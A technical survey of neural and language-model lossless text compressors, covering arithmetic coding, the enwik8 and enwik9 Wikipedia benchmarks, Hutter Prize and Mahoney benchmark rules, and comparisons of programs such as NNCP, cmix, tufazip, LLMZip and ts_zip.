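# Neural and language-model text compressors as tests of the claim that compression is intelligence

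## How a prediction becomes a compressed file, and how results are scored

Lossless compression stores a file in fewer bits so that a second program, the decompressor, can restore the original exactly. Tools such as zip do this mainly by finding repeated strings. Other compressors work by prediction. At each point in the file, a model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and the compressor uses fewer bits to encode the actual symbol when its probability is higher. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) cites work by Schmidhuber and Heil from 1996 that used neural networks as the model. Since 2023, programmers have also used large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots.

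These programs attract attention outside data compression because Matt Mahoney, a compression researcher, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, have argued that compressing text well is closely related to intelligence, so the size of a compressed file can serve as a rough measure of it. Mahoney keeps a public ranking of compressors, and Hutter funds a cash prize. The ranking and the prize both use the same billion bytes of Wikipedia.

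Some compressors train their model on the file as they compress it, which is called online learning. The rest use a pretrained model, and the decompressor needs that model's weights (the numbers set by training) before it can start. Whether a contest counts the size of those weights can affect the result more than how well the model predicts.

### Surprisal

Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, divides a compressor into a model, which estimates probabilities, and a coder, which gives shorter codes to likelier symbols. He regards coding as a solved problem. No procedure can find the best model for every file, and compressors compete on the quality of their models.

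The ideal code length for a symbol to which the model gave probability p is −log₂ p bits, called the symbol's surprisal. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip*, an account of his own compressor, that doubling the probability of the symbol that actually comes next saves exactly one bit.

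The probability of a whole file is the product of the predictions along the way, each made from the text before it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum:

−log₂ P(file) = Σ −log₂ p(symbol | everything before it)

The summed surprisal is the ideal compressed length of the file, and it is also the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model. Training software usually reports this loss as an average per token (a word or a piece of one) and in natural logarithms. To convert a loss of 2.0 per token to bits, we divide by ln 2, about 0.693, which gives 2.89 bits per token. If the tokens average four bytes, the model can compress the text to about 0.72 bits per byte. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that the usual way of training language models already optimises for maximum compression.

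Any compressor can also be used to make predictions. If we append each possible next symbol to a text in turn, a symbol that adds k bits to the compressed size has a corresponding probability of 2⁻ᵏ. Delétang and colleagues used this method to generate new data with gzip, a common general-purpose compressor.

No compressor can shrink every file, because there are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. Mahoney calculates that a given program can shorten fewer than 0.4% of all files by a byte or more. A program that compresses English well must therefore give shorter codes to strings with the patterns of English than to the vast majority of other strings, and the size of its output measures how well its model captures those patterns.

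### Arithmetic coding

Surprisals are rarely whole numbers, but a code that gives each symbol its own string of bits must use a whole number of bits for each. Huffman coding, the best-known code of this type, needs an average of 3.4 bits for a decimal digit when all ten are equally likely, compared with an ideal of 3.32. The waste grows when the model is confident. A symbol with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, but its code takes at least one bit.

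Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this problem by encoding the whole file as a single number between 0 and 1. To encode the message "ant" in an alphabet of three letters, a, n and t, the coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part for the first letter, a, divides that part according to the model's next prediction, and continues in the same way to the end of the message.

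| Step | Prediction for a / n / t | Actual letter | Interval kept | Width | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | a | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.05 / 0.25 / 0.70 | n | 0.025 to 0.15 | 0.125 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 | t | 0.0375 to 0.15 | 0.1125 | 0.15 bits |

The final width is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.1125, and −log₂ 0.1125 is about 3.15, the sum of the three surprisals. The coder now needs a string of binary digits that identifies this interval and no other. The string 0001 works because every binary fraction that begins 0.0001 lies between 0.0625 and 0.125. Three digits are too few because the ranges for 000 (0 to 0.125) and 001 (0.125 to 0.25) both extend beyond the interval.

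The message with 3.15 bits of surprisal takes 4 bits to store because the coder rounds up to a whole number of bits, but it does this once per file, not once per letter. Delétang and colleagues add that the limited precision of a real coder increases the size by a negligible amount with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The compressed size of a billion-byte file is therefore almost exactly its summed surprisal.

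To decode, the decompressor starts from 0001, which is 0.0625, and runs the same model. The first prediction gives the letter a the range 0 to 0.5, which contains 0.0625, so the first letter is a. After "a", the model gives n the range 0.025 to 0.15, which also contains 0.0625, so the second letter is n. After "an", 0.0625 falls in the range for t. The decoder also needs the number of letters, because otherwise it could keep dividing the interval forever. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) includes this requirement in its worked example.

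The compressed file doesn't store the predictions, so the decoder has to recompute each one from the text it has recovered so far. This is why a neural compressor generally takes about as long to restore a file as to compress it. The decoder's predictions must also match the encoder's exactly. Because the interval keeps shrinking, a boundary that is off by one millionth of the current width is off by the entire width about twenty bits later, and the decoder picks a wrong symbol. That symbol then enters the context for all later predictions and ruins the rest of the file. Adler and Tang call even subtle differences "usually immediately fatal" for arithmetic coding.

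Such differences arise easily. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors (GPUs) do not always add in the same order. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026) describes how differences can arise even on one machine. The encoder has the complete text and can evaluate many positions in one pass, while the decoder has to go position by position, which can change the rounding. The paper's solution is to make the encoder follow the decoder's schedule and have both sides convert the model's output to whole-number frequencies that add up to 2²⁴. Ordinary processors can also differ from one another, so *cmix-obias*, a submission to Hutter's prize, comes with a three-second test of whether a processor uses the same built-in table for approximate reciprocals as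 the machine that compressed the file.

### The test files

Nearly all the results that matter here come from compressing two files. enwik9 is the first billion bytes of a dump of the English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006, and enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of the same dump. According to Mahoney's *About the Test Data*, enwik9 has 243,426 article titles, of which 85,560 are redirects, and its text is mixed with timestamps, user names, link brackets and table markup. When Mahoney stripped enwik8 down to roughly what a reader of the web page would see, about 70% of it remained.

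The usual unit is bits per byte (bpb), the compressed size in bits divided by the original size in bytes. An uncompressed file has 8 bpb, and lower is better. For enwik9, a compressed size of 125 million bytes is exactly 1 bpb. The gzip and xz figures below come from Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* and leave out the decompressor, which adds less than 40,000 bytes in each case.

| Method | Size of enwik9 (bytes) | bpb |
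|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000,000 | 8.00 |
| Frequencies of single bytes | 644,561,507 | 5.16 |
| gzip | 322,591,995 | 2.58 |
| xz | 197,331,816 | 1.58 |

gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy, no more than 32 kilobytes back, and then applies Huffman coding. xz also uses pointers to earlier text, but in Mahoney's test it could reach back over the entire file. In his table gzip takes under two minutes to compress enwik9 and xz about an hour and forty minutes, and both restore it in 20 seconds or less. The leading entries are at about half the size of xz's file. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, reported in November that a dozen compressors could beat that figure, which is 0.84 bpb.

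Scores on enwik8 and enwik9 are not interchangeable. gzip gets 2.92 bpb on enwik8 and 2.58 on enwik9. It cannot look back far enough to benefit from a longer file, so the remaining 900 million bytes of enwik9 must be easier to compress. This is partly because the middle of enwik9 has a long run of articles on American towns, apparently written by a program that filled in a template with census figures.

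### Two ways of keeping score

If a contest counted only the compressed file, an entrant could win by putting a copy of enwik9 in the decompressor and submitting an empty file. Counting the decompressor's size as well prevents this. The Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, treats the total as the bits needed to encode the data under a model plus the bits needed to describe the model. A model that assigns probability 1 to enwik9 reduces the first term to zero but has to contain enwik9, while one that assigns equal probability to all files takes almost no space but saves nothing. Good entries fall between these extremes. A pretrained network's weights count toward the total like any other part of the program.

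Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark (LTCB) has ranked programs since May 2006 and offers no prize money. The score is the total size of the compressed enwik9 and a zip archive containing the decompressor and anything else it needs, such as dictionaries or model weights. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* sets no limit on time, memory or disk space. The hardware must be general-purpose and publicly available, so expensive GPUs are allowed. The decompressor must work without a network connection, and an entry only has to work on enwik9.

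The Hutter Prize has much stricter hardware limits. Its current rules forbid GPUs and limit memory to 10 GB and temporary disk space to 100 GB. The compressor and the decompressor may each run for up to 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test. One core of the Intel test laptop scores about 1,427, which allows 49 hours, while all four cores together score about 4,667, which allows 15. An entrant may therefore use several cores but gains little by it, because the rule effectively limits total computation. People often simplify these limits to one processor core, 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours, and *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* also refers to roughly one core.

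The Hutter Prize normally counts the size of the compressor as well as that of a self-extracting archive, whereas the LTCB leaves out the compressor. So fx2-cmix has a total of 110,351,665 bytes on the LTCB and 110,793,128 in the record table of the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. An entry must improve on the record by at least 1%, and it wins the same percentage of €500,000. fx2-cmix won €7,950 in September 2024 for an improvement of 1.59%. Winners must publish their source code.

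### Why Mahoney and Hutter connect compression with intelligence

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the compression ratio on a standard text as an objective, numerical alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. His *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* argues at length that a perfect model of text could hold such a conversation. If the model can compute the probability P of any string that people might write, it can compute the probability of each answer a to a question q as P(qa)/P(q), and answers drawn from that distribution would be indistinguishable from a person's. Getting the probabilities right takes knowledge of language and of the world. For example, "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost alike, so choosing between them requires a model of what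 people are likely to say. To the objection that humans understand text yet cannot compress it efficiently, Mahoney replies that humans have the model but, because neurons are noisy, cannot compute exactly the same probabilities twice, as a decompressor must. Computers can do this easily. The argument concerns ideal compression, and he left open whether the benchmark would lead to artificial intelligence.

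On the Hutter Prize's pages, Hutter informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues that acting well requires predicting what will happen, and that whoever compresses better can predict better. The digits 14159… look random until someone recognises them as the decimals of π, and then a short program can both replace the list and supply the next digit. Hutter also has a theorem that, in an unknown environment that a computer could simulate, the best strategy is to assume that the shortest program consistent with all observations so far is producing them. No computer can carry out that strategy in full, but a smaller file is evidence that a compressor has found more of the regularities. Hutter chose Wikipedia as a sample of human knowledge. To show what predicting such text requires, he removed twelve words from an encyclopedia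 passage on markup languages. Matching patterns is enough to guess a few of them, but others require knowledge of English grammar, one requires the concept of counting, and the last few require some expertise in markup. A program needs hardly any bits to encode a word it can predict in this way, and Hutter expects that programs will have to become smarter to keep breaking the record.

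## Compressors that learn from the file itself: cmix, NNCP and tufazip

The leading programs on enwik9 learn most of its patterns while they compress it. They start with little or no knowledge of English and adjust their predictions after each piece of text. Their decompressors make the same adjustments, so the compressed file does not have to contain the learned weights.

### How online learning works

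Fabrice Bellard's NNCP is a simple example because one neural network makes all its predictions. Bellard (2019), in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks*, describes a loop that repeats until the end of the file. The network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, the arithmetic coder encodes the actual symbol, and a training step then adjusts the weights so that the network would have given that symbol a higher probability.

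The decompressor starts from the same initial weights. It makes the first prediction, uses it to decode the first symbol, and then carries out the same training step on that symbol. Its weights now match the encoder's again, so its second prediction will match too. The encoder must code each symbol before training on it, because otherwise the decompressor would need the symbol in order to decode it.

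Version 3 of NNCP has 199 million weights, or parameters. Storing them at two bytes each would take 398 MB, more than three times the size of its compressed enwik9. The decompressor doesn't include the weights and takes 197,491 bytes.

In exchange, the compressed file includes the extra bits used while the network still predicts poorly. An untrained network that chooses among 16,388 symbols gives them all roughly equal probabilities, so the first symbol takes about 14 bits. Later symbols take fewer bits on average as the network learns. Developers of language models usually report the loss after training has finished, but NNCP's result is an average over the whole file, so Bellard reads it as a measure of how fast a network learns.

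The decompressor trains the network again, so its weights and predictions must match the encoder's to the last bit. To ensure this, Bellard wrote his own C library, NC, which uses only a few basic operations, such as multiply-add, division and square root. The IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic defines the exact results of these operations. NC builds its other functions from them and uses no outside mathematics library, so the results are the same on every processor and operating system that meets the standard.

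In the 2019 version with an LSTM, a network that carries a fixed-size memory from symbol to symbol, the encoder could process 20 symbols at once. The NC library also automatically converted this procedure into one that the decoder could follow symbol by symbol. The encoder and decoder then each trained on all 20 symbols together. Decompression took 1.5 times as long as compression.

Bellard gave up some portability in the next version. It ran on a GPU through PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library that guarantees identical results only on identical hardware and software (Bellard, 2021, *NNCP v2*). The encoder and decoder now performed the same steps and took about the same time. Version 3 went back to C, with support for Nvidia GPUs.

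### cmix and context mixing

Byron Knoll released cmix in 2014, using code from PAQ, a series of compressors that Mahoney began. It uses hundreds of small models instead of one large network. One might predict from the last three bytes, another from the current word and the one before it, and another from the longest earlier passage that matches the current one. Most of them keep statistics on what followed the same context the last few times it appeared. They learn quickly, so a name that has appeared once is already easier to predict the second time.

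Context mixing combines these predictions into one. cmix works bit by bit, so each model i only has to supply a probability pᵢ that the next bit is 1. The mixer first converts each probability to a scale that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 0 for an even chance:

st(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

It then multiplies each converted prediction by a weight wᵢ, adds them up and converts the sum back to a probability:

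p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ wᵢ st(pᵢ)))

Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, with weights 1 and 0.5. The converted predictions are 1.386 and 0.405, and their weighted sum is 1.386 + 0.203 = 1.589, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.83. A weighted average would have given 0.73. This method, called logistic mixing, can produce a more extreme probability than either model because agreement between them counts as additional evidence. It also gives extra influence to predictions close to 0 or 1, where the conversion stretches the scale.

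Once the coder has encoded the actual bit y (0 or 1), the mixer corrects its weights:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (y − p) st(pᵢ)

Here η is a small learning rate, say 0.02. If the bit in the example is 1, the error y − p is 0.17, and the weights rise slightly, to 1.005 and 0.501. If the bit is 0, the error is −0.83, and the weights fall to 0.977 and 0.493. The first model's weight falls more because that model was more confident in the wrong answer. This rule is gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the surprisal of the bit just coded. This kind of mixer is a neural network with a single layer. It usually keeps many sets of weights and selects one by context, so a model can have a high weight inside link brackets and a low one in ordinary prose.

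Mahoney records the results of 21 versions of cmix, and two of the upgrades work almost as experiments. Version 12, in 2016, added an LSTM to its models. The compressed enwik9 shrank from 122,977,954 to 121,718,424 bytes, or 1.0%, and the running time rose by half. An LSTM can shrink the file by much more than 1.0% on its own. Knoll's separate program lstm-compress, which needs only 9 MB of memory, reduces enwik9 to 174 million bytes, so most of what the network learned in cmix must have duplicated what the other models already predicted.

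Version 19 of cmix, released in 2021, adopted changes from two Hutter Prize entries. The most important was starlit's article reordering, which places similar articles next to each other before compression. This helps a model that learns as it compresses, because a subject's names and phrases recur soon after the model has learned them. The compressed size of enwik9 fell by 3.7%, and the running time hardly changed.

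The same upgrade saved only 345 bytes on enwik8, out of 14.8 million. starlit reorders the articles of enwik9 but not those of enwik8, which suggests that cmix had become hardly any better at predicting text in general. Reordering may not explain the whole 3.7%, because part of it may come from the second entry, cmix-hp, which enlarged one of starlit's counting models and saved 1.1% on enwik9. Even so, reordering the articles probably saved more than the neural network had.

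fx2-cmix, a trimmed and retuned relative of cmix that fits the Hutter Prize's limits, takes reordering further. Orav and Knoll (2024), in *fx2-cmix*, describe how they used a pretrained language model to turn each article into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content. They reduced each list to one number, sorted and grouped the articles by it, and moved special types such as disambiguation pages to the end by hand. The decompressor does not need the language model, so its size does not count. The resulting order and the program's dictionary together take only about 0.3 MB in compressed form. Knowledge from text outside enwik9 can therefore help an entry at very little cost in bytes.

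Other parts of fx2-cmix's improvement came from hand-written grammar. The program reduces words to their stems, labels some of them as articles, conjunctions or prepositions, and keeps four histories of recent words. Some histories leave out function words, so that a model can predict from the last few content words. Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with large gains. The Hutter Prize rules allow entries to be tuned to this one file, and Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries overfit it.

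### NNCP

Before NNCP's network processes the text, a preprocessor shortens it. It replaces each capital letter with a lower-case one and a marker, so that "The" and "the" can share a symbol. It then builds a dictionary by repeatedly joining two existing symbols into a new one, much as language-model tokenizers do. At each step it chooses the pair that should most reduce the number of bits needed to code the symbols by frequency alone. The final vocabulary has about 16,000 symbols, and the dictionary adds only about 60,000 bytes to the total.

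In 2019 Bellard compared an LSTM with a Transformer, which looks back over the earlier text instead of keeping a running memory. The Transformer was already the stronger design in language-modelling research, but its output was 7% larger than the LSTM's on enwik8 and 1.7% larger on enwik9. The LSTM had 151 million parameters and the Transformer had 36 million, but most of the difference was in the input table, which holds a set of numbers for each symbol. Without that table, the LSTM had 36 million and the Transformer had 27 million. Bellard's plot of the compression rate along the file shows that the Transformer learned more slowly but eventually did as well or better, which explains why the gap was smaller on enwik9, the longer file.

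Version 2 switched to a Transformer and made up for its slow learning by repeating the training. Every 500,000 symbols, the program retrains on the last 10 million, so it trains on each symbol about 20 more times. The decompressor can do the same because it has already recovered that text. During retraining, the program randomly disables parts of the network to keep it from memorising the text, a technique called dropout.

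From May 2019 to version 3.2 in October 2023, NNCP's compressed enwik9 fell from 125.6 to 106.6 MB, or 15%. Part of this reduction came before the new design, as tuning and enlarging the LSTM had brought the size down to 119.2 MB by November 2019. Later gains came from both larger models and better settings. Bellard released version 2 in two sizes, with 56 and 187 million parameters, and the larger one reduced the compressed size by 1.7%. Version 3 had slightly more parameters, 199 million, and its improved settings reduced it by another 1.9% while running three times as fast in about a quarter of the memory. For comparison, Bellard's later program *ts_zip*, which starts from a pretrained network of 169 million parameters, compresses enwik9 to 135.4 MB.

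### tufazip

Tommy He of Tufa Labs, an AI research company, published tufazip in October 2026. Its Transformer has 12 layers and 163 million parameters and learns online as NNCP's does, but it starts from a smaller pretrained model. This model has 34 million parameters and is stored in 4.33 MB, about one bit per parameter. The program copies the smaller model's two trained layers into the 12 layers of the full network. The copies are independent and diverge as the network trains on enwik9.

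tufazip therefore belongs partly with the pretrained compressors, although its starting model is tiny by their standards. The head start has to save more than those 4.33 MB to be worthwhile. The total is 105,388,353 bytes, 1.7% less than NNCP's. Without the starting model, about 101.1 MB remain for the compressed text and the decoder, compared with 107.3 MB for NNCP. The head start cannot take credit for the whole difference, since tufazip also uses far more computing power.

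### Size, time and memory

The sizes below include the decompressor. The enwik9 file has a billion bytes, so one nanosecond per byte is one second for the whole file, and 86,400 nanoseconds per byte is a day.

| Program | Predictor | Total size (bytes) | bpb | Time to compress / decompress | Memory and processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tufazip | Transformer | 105,388,353 | 0.843 | about 7 / 7 days | two Nvidia B200 GPUs |
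| NNCP v3.2 | Transformer | 107,261,318 | 0.858 | 2.8 / 2.8 days | 7.6 GB, one RTX 3090 GPU |
| cmix v21 | hybrid | 108,244,767 | 0.866 | 7.2 / 7.4 days | 31 GB, CPU |
| fx2-cmix | hybrid | 110,351,665 | 0.883 | similar / 3.1 days | 8.8 GB, CPU |
| jax-compress | LSTM | 113,454,314 | 0.908 | 1.3 / 1.3 days | 41.9 GB, one Google TPU |
| xz | earlier matches | 197,368,568 | 1.579 | 1.6 hours / 20 seconds | 6 GB, CPU |

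The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. Mahoney's laptop took 3.1 days to decompress the fx2-cmix file, while Orav and Knoll report 65 hours on a rented server. cmix produces a file 45% smaller than xz does, but it processes only about 1,600 bytes a second and takes some 32,000 times as long as xz to decompress. Near the top of the table, small gains take much more computation. tufazip beats NNCP by 1.7% but needs a week on two data-centre GPUs, while NNCP needs less than three days on one gaming graphics card.

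jax-compress, which Knoll released in March 2026, uses an LSTM alone and runs on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. (Mahoney's listed total leaves out its decompressor of 60,872 bytes, which the table adds.) It is a new version of his tensorflow-compress, whose first release in 2020 reached only 159.7 MB. It also borrows fx2-cmix's article order, yet its compressed enwik9 is just 0.1% smaller than its predecessor's, while its enwik8 is 2.5% smaller. Too much else may have changed between the two programs to isolate the effect of the order, but these figures give no reason to expect that reordering helps every compressor as much as it seems to have helped cmix.

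### The standings in 2026

On 25 March 2026, NNCP v3.2 ranked first on Mahoney's benchmark, followed by cmix v21 and fx2-cmix. tufazip entered in second place on 7 September, so by then another program had got below 105.4 MB. Mahoney calls tufazip the best entry with a neural network as its only predictor, which means that the new leader was a hybrid, a compressor that mixes a network's predictions with those of hand-designed statistical models. He does not name it in his summary. The dozen compressors that Downing counted ahead of tufazip in November were all hybrids too.

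Hybrids also hold the Hutter Prize, where the ban on GPUs makes it very hard to train a large network within the time limit. In June 2026 fx2-cmix still held the record, and a new winner needed a total below 109,685,197 bytes. Ibrahim Marcouch has since built cmix-lex on fx2-cmix, and *cmix-obias*, a submission to the prize, builds on cmix-lex. The documentation for cmix-obias lists 15 optimisations that made the program 76% faster. The time saved allowed a larger LSTM with 256 cells, whose output the program adjusts using the predictions of one of its counting models. The program also includes a second, very small network that is already trained, with weights of 23,002 bytes, so it combines pretraining and online learning as tufazip does, but on a much smaller scale. The submission page does not give a compressed size, and the prize committee must allow at least 30 days for public comment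 before it makes any award.

The results on the two test files suggest why hybrids do so well. On enwik8, cmix v21 beats NNCP v3.2 by 2.0%. On enwik9, which is ten times as long, NNCP's compressed file is 1.2% smaller than cmix's, even though cmix has the benefit of reordered articles. A counting model can use a rare name after seeing it once, whereas a network changes its weights gradually and needs more text to benefit from learning general patterns. A hybrid can combine these strengths, and if one of its models is useless, the mixer learns to give it little weight. Adding counting models to a strong network should therefore rarely make the result much worse. The success of hybrids means that hand-written statistics can still predict some things that the network has not learned after a single pass through a billion bytes, not that they predict English better than a Transformer does.

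## Compressors that start from a trained language model: LLMZip, ts_zip and their successors

A compressor with a pretrained model avoids the extra bits that NNCP uses while its network is learning, because the model predicts English well from the first word. In the simplest programs the weights never change, so the compressor and decompressor only need identical copies of them. The sizes below exclude the weights unless noted.

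### LLMZip

*LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) used LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, as the predictor. *Waiting to Decompress* (Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues) describes this as the first proposal to compress text with a large language model. LLaMA uses a window of earlier tokens to estimate the probability that each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary comes next.

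LLMZip tests three ways of turning these predictions into bits. The simplest sorts the vocabulary from most to least likely and records the position of the actual token, counting from 0. In the paper's example, the model ranks "reading" first and "writing" second, and the text continues with "writing", so the program records a 1. With a good model, the recorded positions are mostly zeros and other small numbers, which zlib, a general-purpose compression library, can then shrink. The decoder runs the same model, sorts the vocabulary the same way and picks the token at the recorded position.

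Ranks don't record how confident the model was. If its first guess is correct, the rank is 0 whether the model gave that token a probability of 99% or 20%. The second method uses the probabilities, giving a token with probability p its own code of −log₂ p bits, rounded up to a whole number. The third method is arithmetic coding.

| Coding method | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Ranks compressed with zlib | 1.081 |
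| Separate code for each token | 0.845 |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.710 |
| Summed surprisal (ideal) | 0.709 |

Tokens averaged 4.6 characters, so rounding up wasted about 0.6 bits per token.

These results come from a sample of one million tokens, or 4,568,855 characters, of text8, a 100 MB file of Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces. Valmeekam and colleagues could not run the model on all of text8, and they did not compress enwik9, which keeps its capitals, punctuation and markup, so their 0.71 bits per character is not comparable with a score on that file. The 1.4 and 1.2 bits per character they list for the older compressors ZPAQ and paq8h are for the whole of text8. LLaMA with arithmetic coding compressed about half a million characters from a book that Project Gutenberg had just released to 0.843 bits per character.

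A longer context window improved compression, with diminishing returns. The rate fell from 0.915 bits per character with 31 tokens of context to 0.752 with 127 and 0.710 with 511. Running the model with the longest window took about 16 times as long as with the shortest.

*FineZip* (Mittu, Bu and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the method with a newer model, Llama-3 8B, on the first 10 MB of enwik8. With arithmetic coding, the compressor reached 0.636 bpb and took 9.4 days. At that speed, enwik9 would take more than two and a half years.

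### ts_zip and the comparison with online learning

Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a much smaller model, with 169 million parameters stored in 8 bits each. The model is an RWKV, which carries a fixed-size memory forward as an LSTM does, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the preceding text. The program runs at up to 1 MB/s on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. At that speed enwik9 takes about 17 minutes, compared with 2.8 days for NNCP. In *L3TC*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured 180 KB/s for ts_zip and 280 bytes per second for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, both on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

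ts_zip compresses enwik8 to 13,825,741 bytes (1.106 bpb) and enwik9 to 135,443,237 bytes (1.084 bpb). Its enwik8 is smaller than NNCP's, which takes 14.9 MB, but its enwik9 is much larger than NNCP's 106.6 MB. We can estimate the rate on the last 900 MB of enwik9 by subtracting the enwik8 sizes. The first row below is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for which Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, gives the NNCP figure.

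| Text | Length | ts_zip (bpb) | NNCP (bpb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice29.txt | 0.15 MB | 1.14 | 3.96 |
| enwik8 | 100 MB | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Rest of enwik9 | 900 MB | about 1.08 | about 0.82 |

NNCP does worse than gzip on the short book because the file ends before the network has learned much. By the end of enwik8 it has nearly caught up with ts_zip, and over the rest of enwik9 it uses about a quarter fewer bits than ts_zip. If NNCP compressed at its average rate for the rest of enwik9 as soon as enwik8 ended, it would overtake ts_zip after about 33 MB more. It probably overtakes ts_zip later than that, since the network improves gradually.

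Some of NNCP's improvement comes from the later part of enwik9 being easier to compress. By the same subtraction, the rate for gzip, which cannot learn from distant text, is 13% lower on the last 900 MB than on the first 100 MB. The drop is 2% for ts_zip and 32% for NNCP, so most of NNCP's drop probably comes from learning.

The subtraction is approximate because the enwik8 and enwik9 results come from separate runs. ts_zip uses the same fixed model in both, so the first 100 MB should take about the same space each time. NNCP builds its dictionary from the file it is compressing, and its settings may differ between runs, so its first 100 MB of enwik9 may not take exactly 14.9 MB.

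### Adapting a pretrained model to the file

A pretrained compressor can also learn from the file it compresses. FineZip briefly trains Llama-3 8B on the text before compressing it, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In tests with three language models, this step reduced the compressed size by about 8%. The decompressor also needs the additional weights. Mittu and colleagues consider this overhead very small because it does not grow with the file, but Kipf and colleagues estimate that LoRA typically adds tens of megabytes to a 7-billion-parameter model. That is more than the 10 MB sample on which Mittu and colleagues tested FineZip.

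FineZip also divides the text into chunks of 512 tokens and predicts each token only from earlier ones in its chunk. A GPU can then process many chunks at once, although tokens near the start of a chunk have little context.

| Method, on the first 10 MB of enwik8 | bpb | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|
| LLMZip, arithmetic coding | 0.636 | 9.4 days |
| LLMZip, ranks | 0.930 | 9.5 days |
| FineZip, arithmetic coding | 0.638 | 9.1 days |
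| FineZip, ranks | 1.024 | 4.2 hours |
| FineZip, ranks, 4-bit weights | 1.156 | 1.1 hours |
| NNCP | 1.202 | 4.2 hours |

The paper's headline 54-fold speedup over LLMZip applies to the version of FineZip that stores ranks and compresses them with bzip2. With arithmetic coding, FineZip matched LLMZip's compression but took almost as long. The model should take about the same time to run in either version, so slow coding software probably accounted for most of the nine days.

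Tacconelli's program Nacrith learns during compression. It combines SmolLM2, a Transformer with 135 million parameters, with running statistics on which tokens have followed the last one to four tokens in the file. In February 2026 it compressed enwik8 to 11,737,280 bytes, or 0.939 bpb, which is 15% smaller than ts_zip's result. Tacconelli added the components one at a time on the first megabyte of enwik8:

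| Version | bpb |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2 with arithmetic coding | 1.817 |
| With more precise probabilities | 1.300 |
| With a correction for tokens the model over- or underpredicts | 1.285 |
| With the running statistics | 0.897 |
| Full program | 0.896 |

The first improvement fixed a fault in the coding step. An arithmetic coder uses whole-number frequencies and can encode a token only if its frequency is at least 1. SmolLM2 has 49,152 tokens, so when the frequencies add up to only 65,536, these minimums take up 75% of the total. Even a token predicted with probability near 1 is then coded with a probability of only about 1/4, which takes 2 bits. Raising the total to 2²⁴ reduces the loss to about 0.004 bits per token.

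The running statistics then saved another 30%, a surprising amount for such a simple model. Nacrith's mixer gives more weight to whichever model has predicted better overall, so within a few dozen tokens it gave the statistics almost none. The gain came from a separate rule, which skips the Transformer and uses the statistics alone for any token where their prediction is certain enough (an expected surprisal below 1.5 bits). The context-dependent weights in cmix's mixer can have a similar effect.

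Tacconelli also reports that Nacrith beats FineZip's 1.024 bpb with a model one-sixtieth the size. FineZip got that figure by coding ranks on a 10 MB sample. With arithmetic coding, the larger model got 0.638 bpb on the same sample, so the comparison mainly shows how much compression FineZip lost by using ranks. Nacrith is slow, at about 21 tokens per second on an old GTX 1050 Ti graphics card.

### Smaller models for higher speed

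Zhang and colleagues designed L3TC to run fast enough for everyday use. Its RWKV models have between 200,000 and 12 million parameters. A vocabulary of 16,000 tokens shortens the last step of each prediction, and the program stores rare characters directly as bytes. Zhang and colleagues train the network with extra branches, then merge them into the main weights so that they add nothing to the running time.

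*OmniZip* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to images, speech, gene sequences and databases. Parts of its network have four versions, called experts, and the program uses two for each token. This increases the network's capacity without a matching increase in computation.

| Program | Parameters (millions) | enwik9 (bpb) | Speed on an A100 (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3TC | 0.2 | 1.48 | 4,350 |
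| L3TC | 3.2 | 1.30 | 2,500 |
| OmniZip | 4.8 | 1.37 | 1,223 |
| OmniZip | 38 | 1.01 | 1,015 |
| OmniZip | 152 | 0.98 | 420 |
| ts_zip | 169 | 1.08 | 180 |

The smallest L3TC model also reached 1.3 MB/s on an iPhone 12, and the smallest OmniZip model reached about 1 MB/s on a laptop processor. The 3.2-million-parameter L3TC model compresses enwik9 to a file 18% smaller than the one xz produces, or about 15% smaller counting the model's 6.4 MB of weights. However, Zhang and colleagues calculated their speeds from the network's running time alone, so a complete decompressor would be slower.

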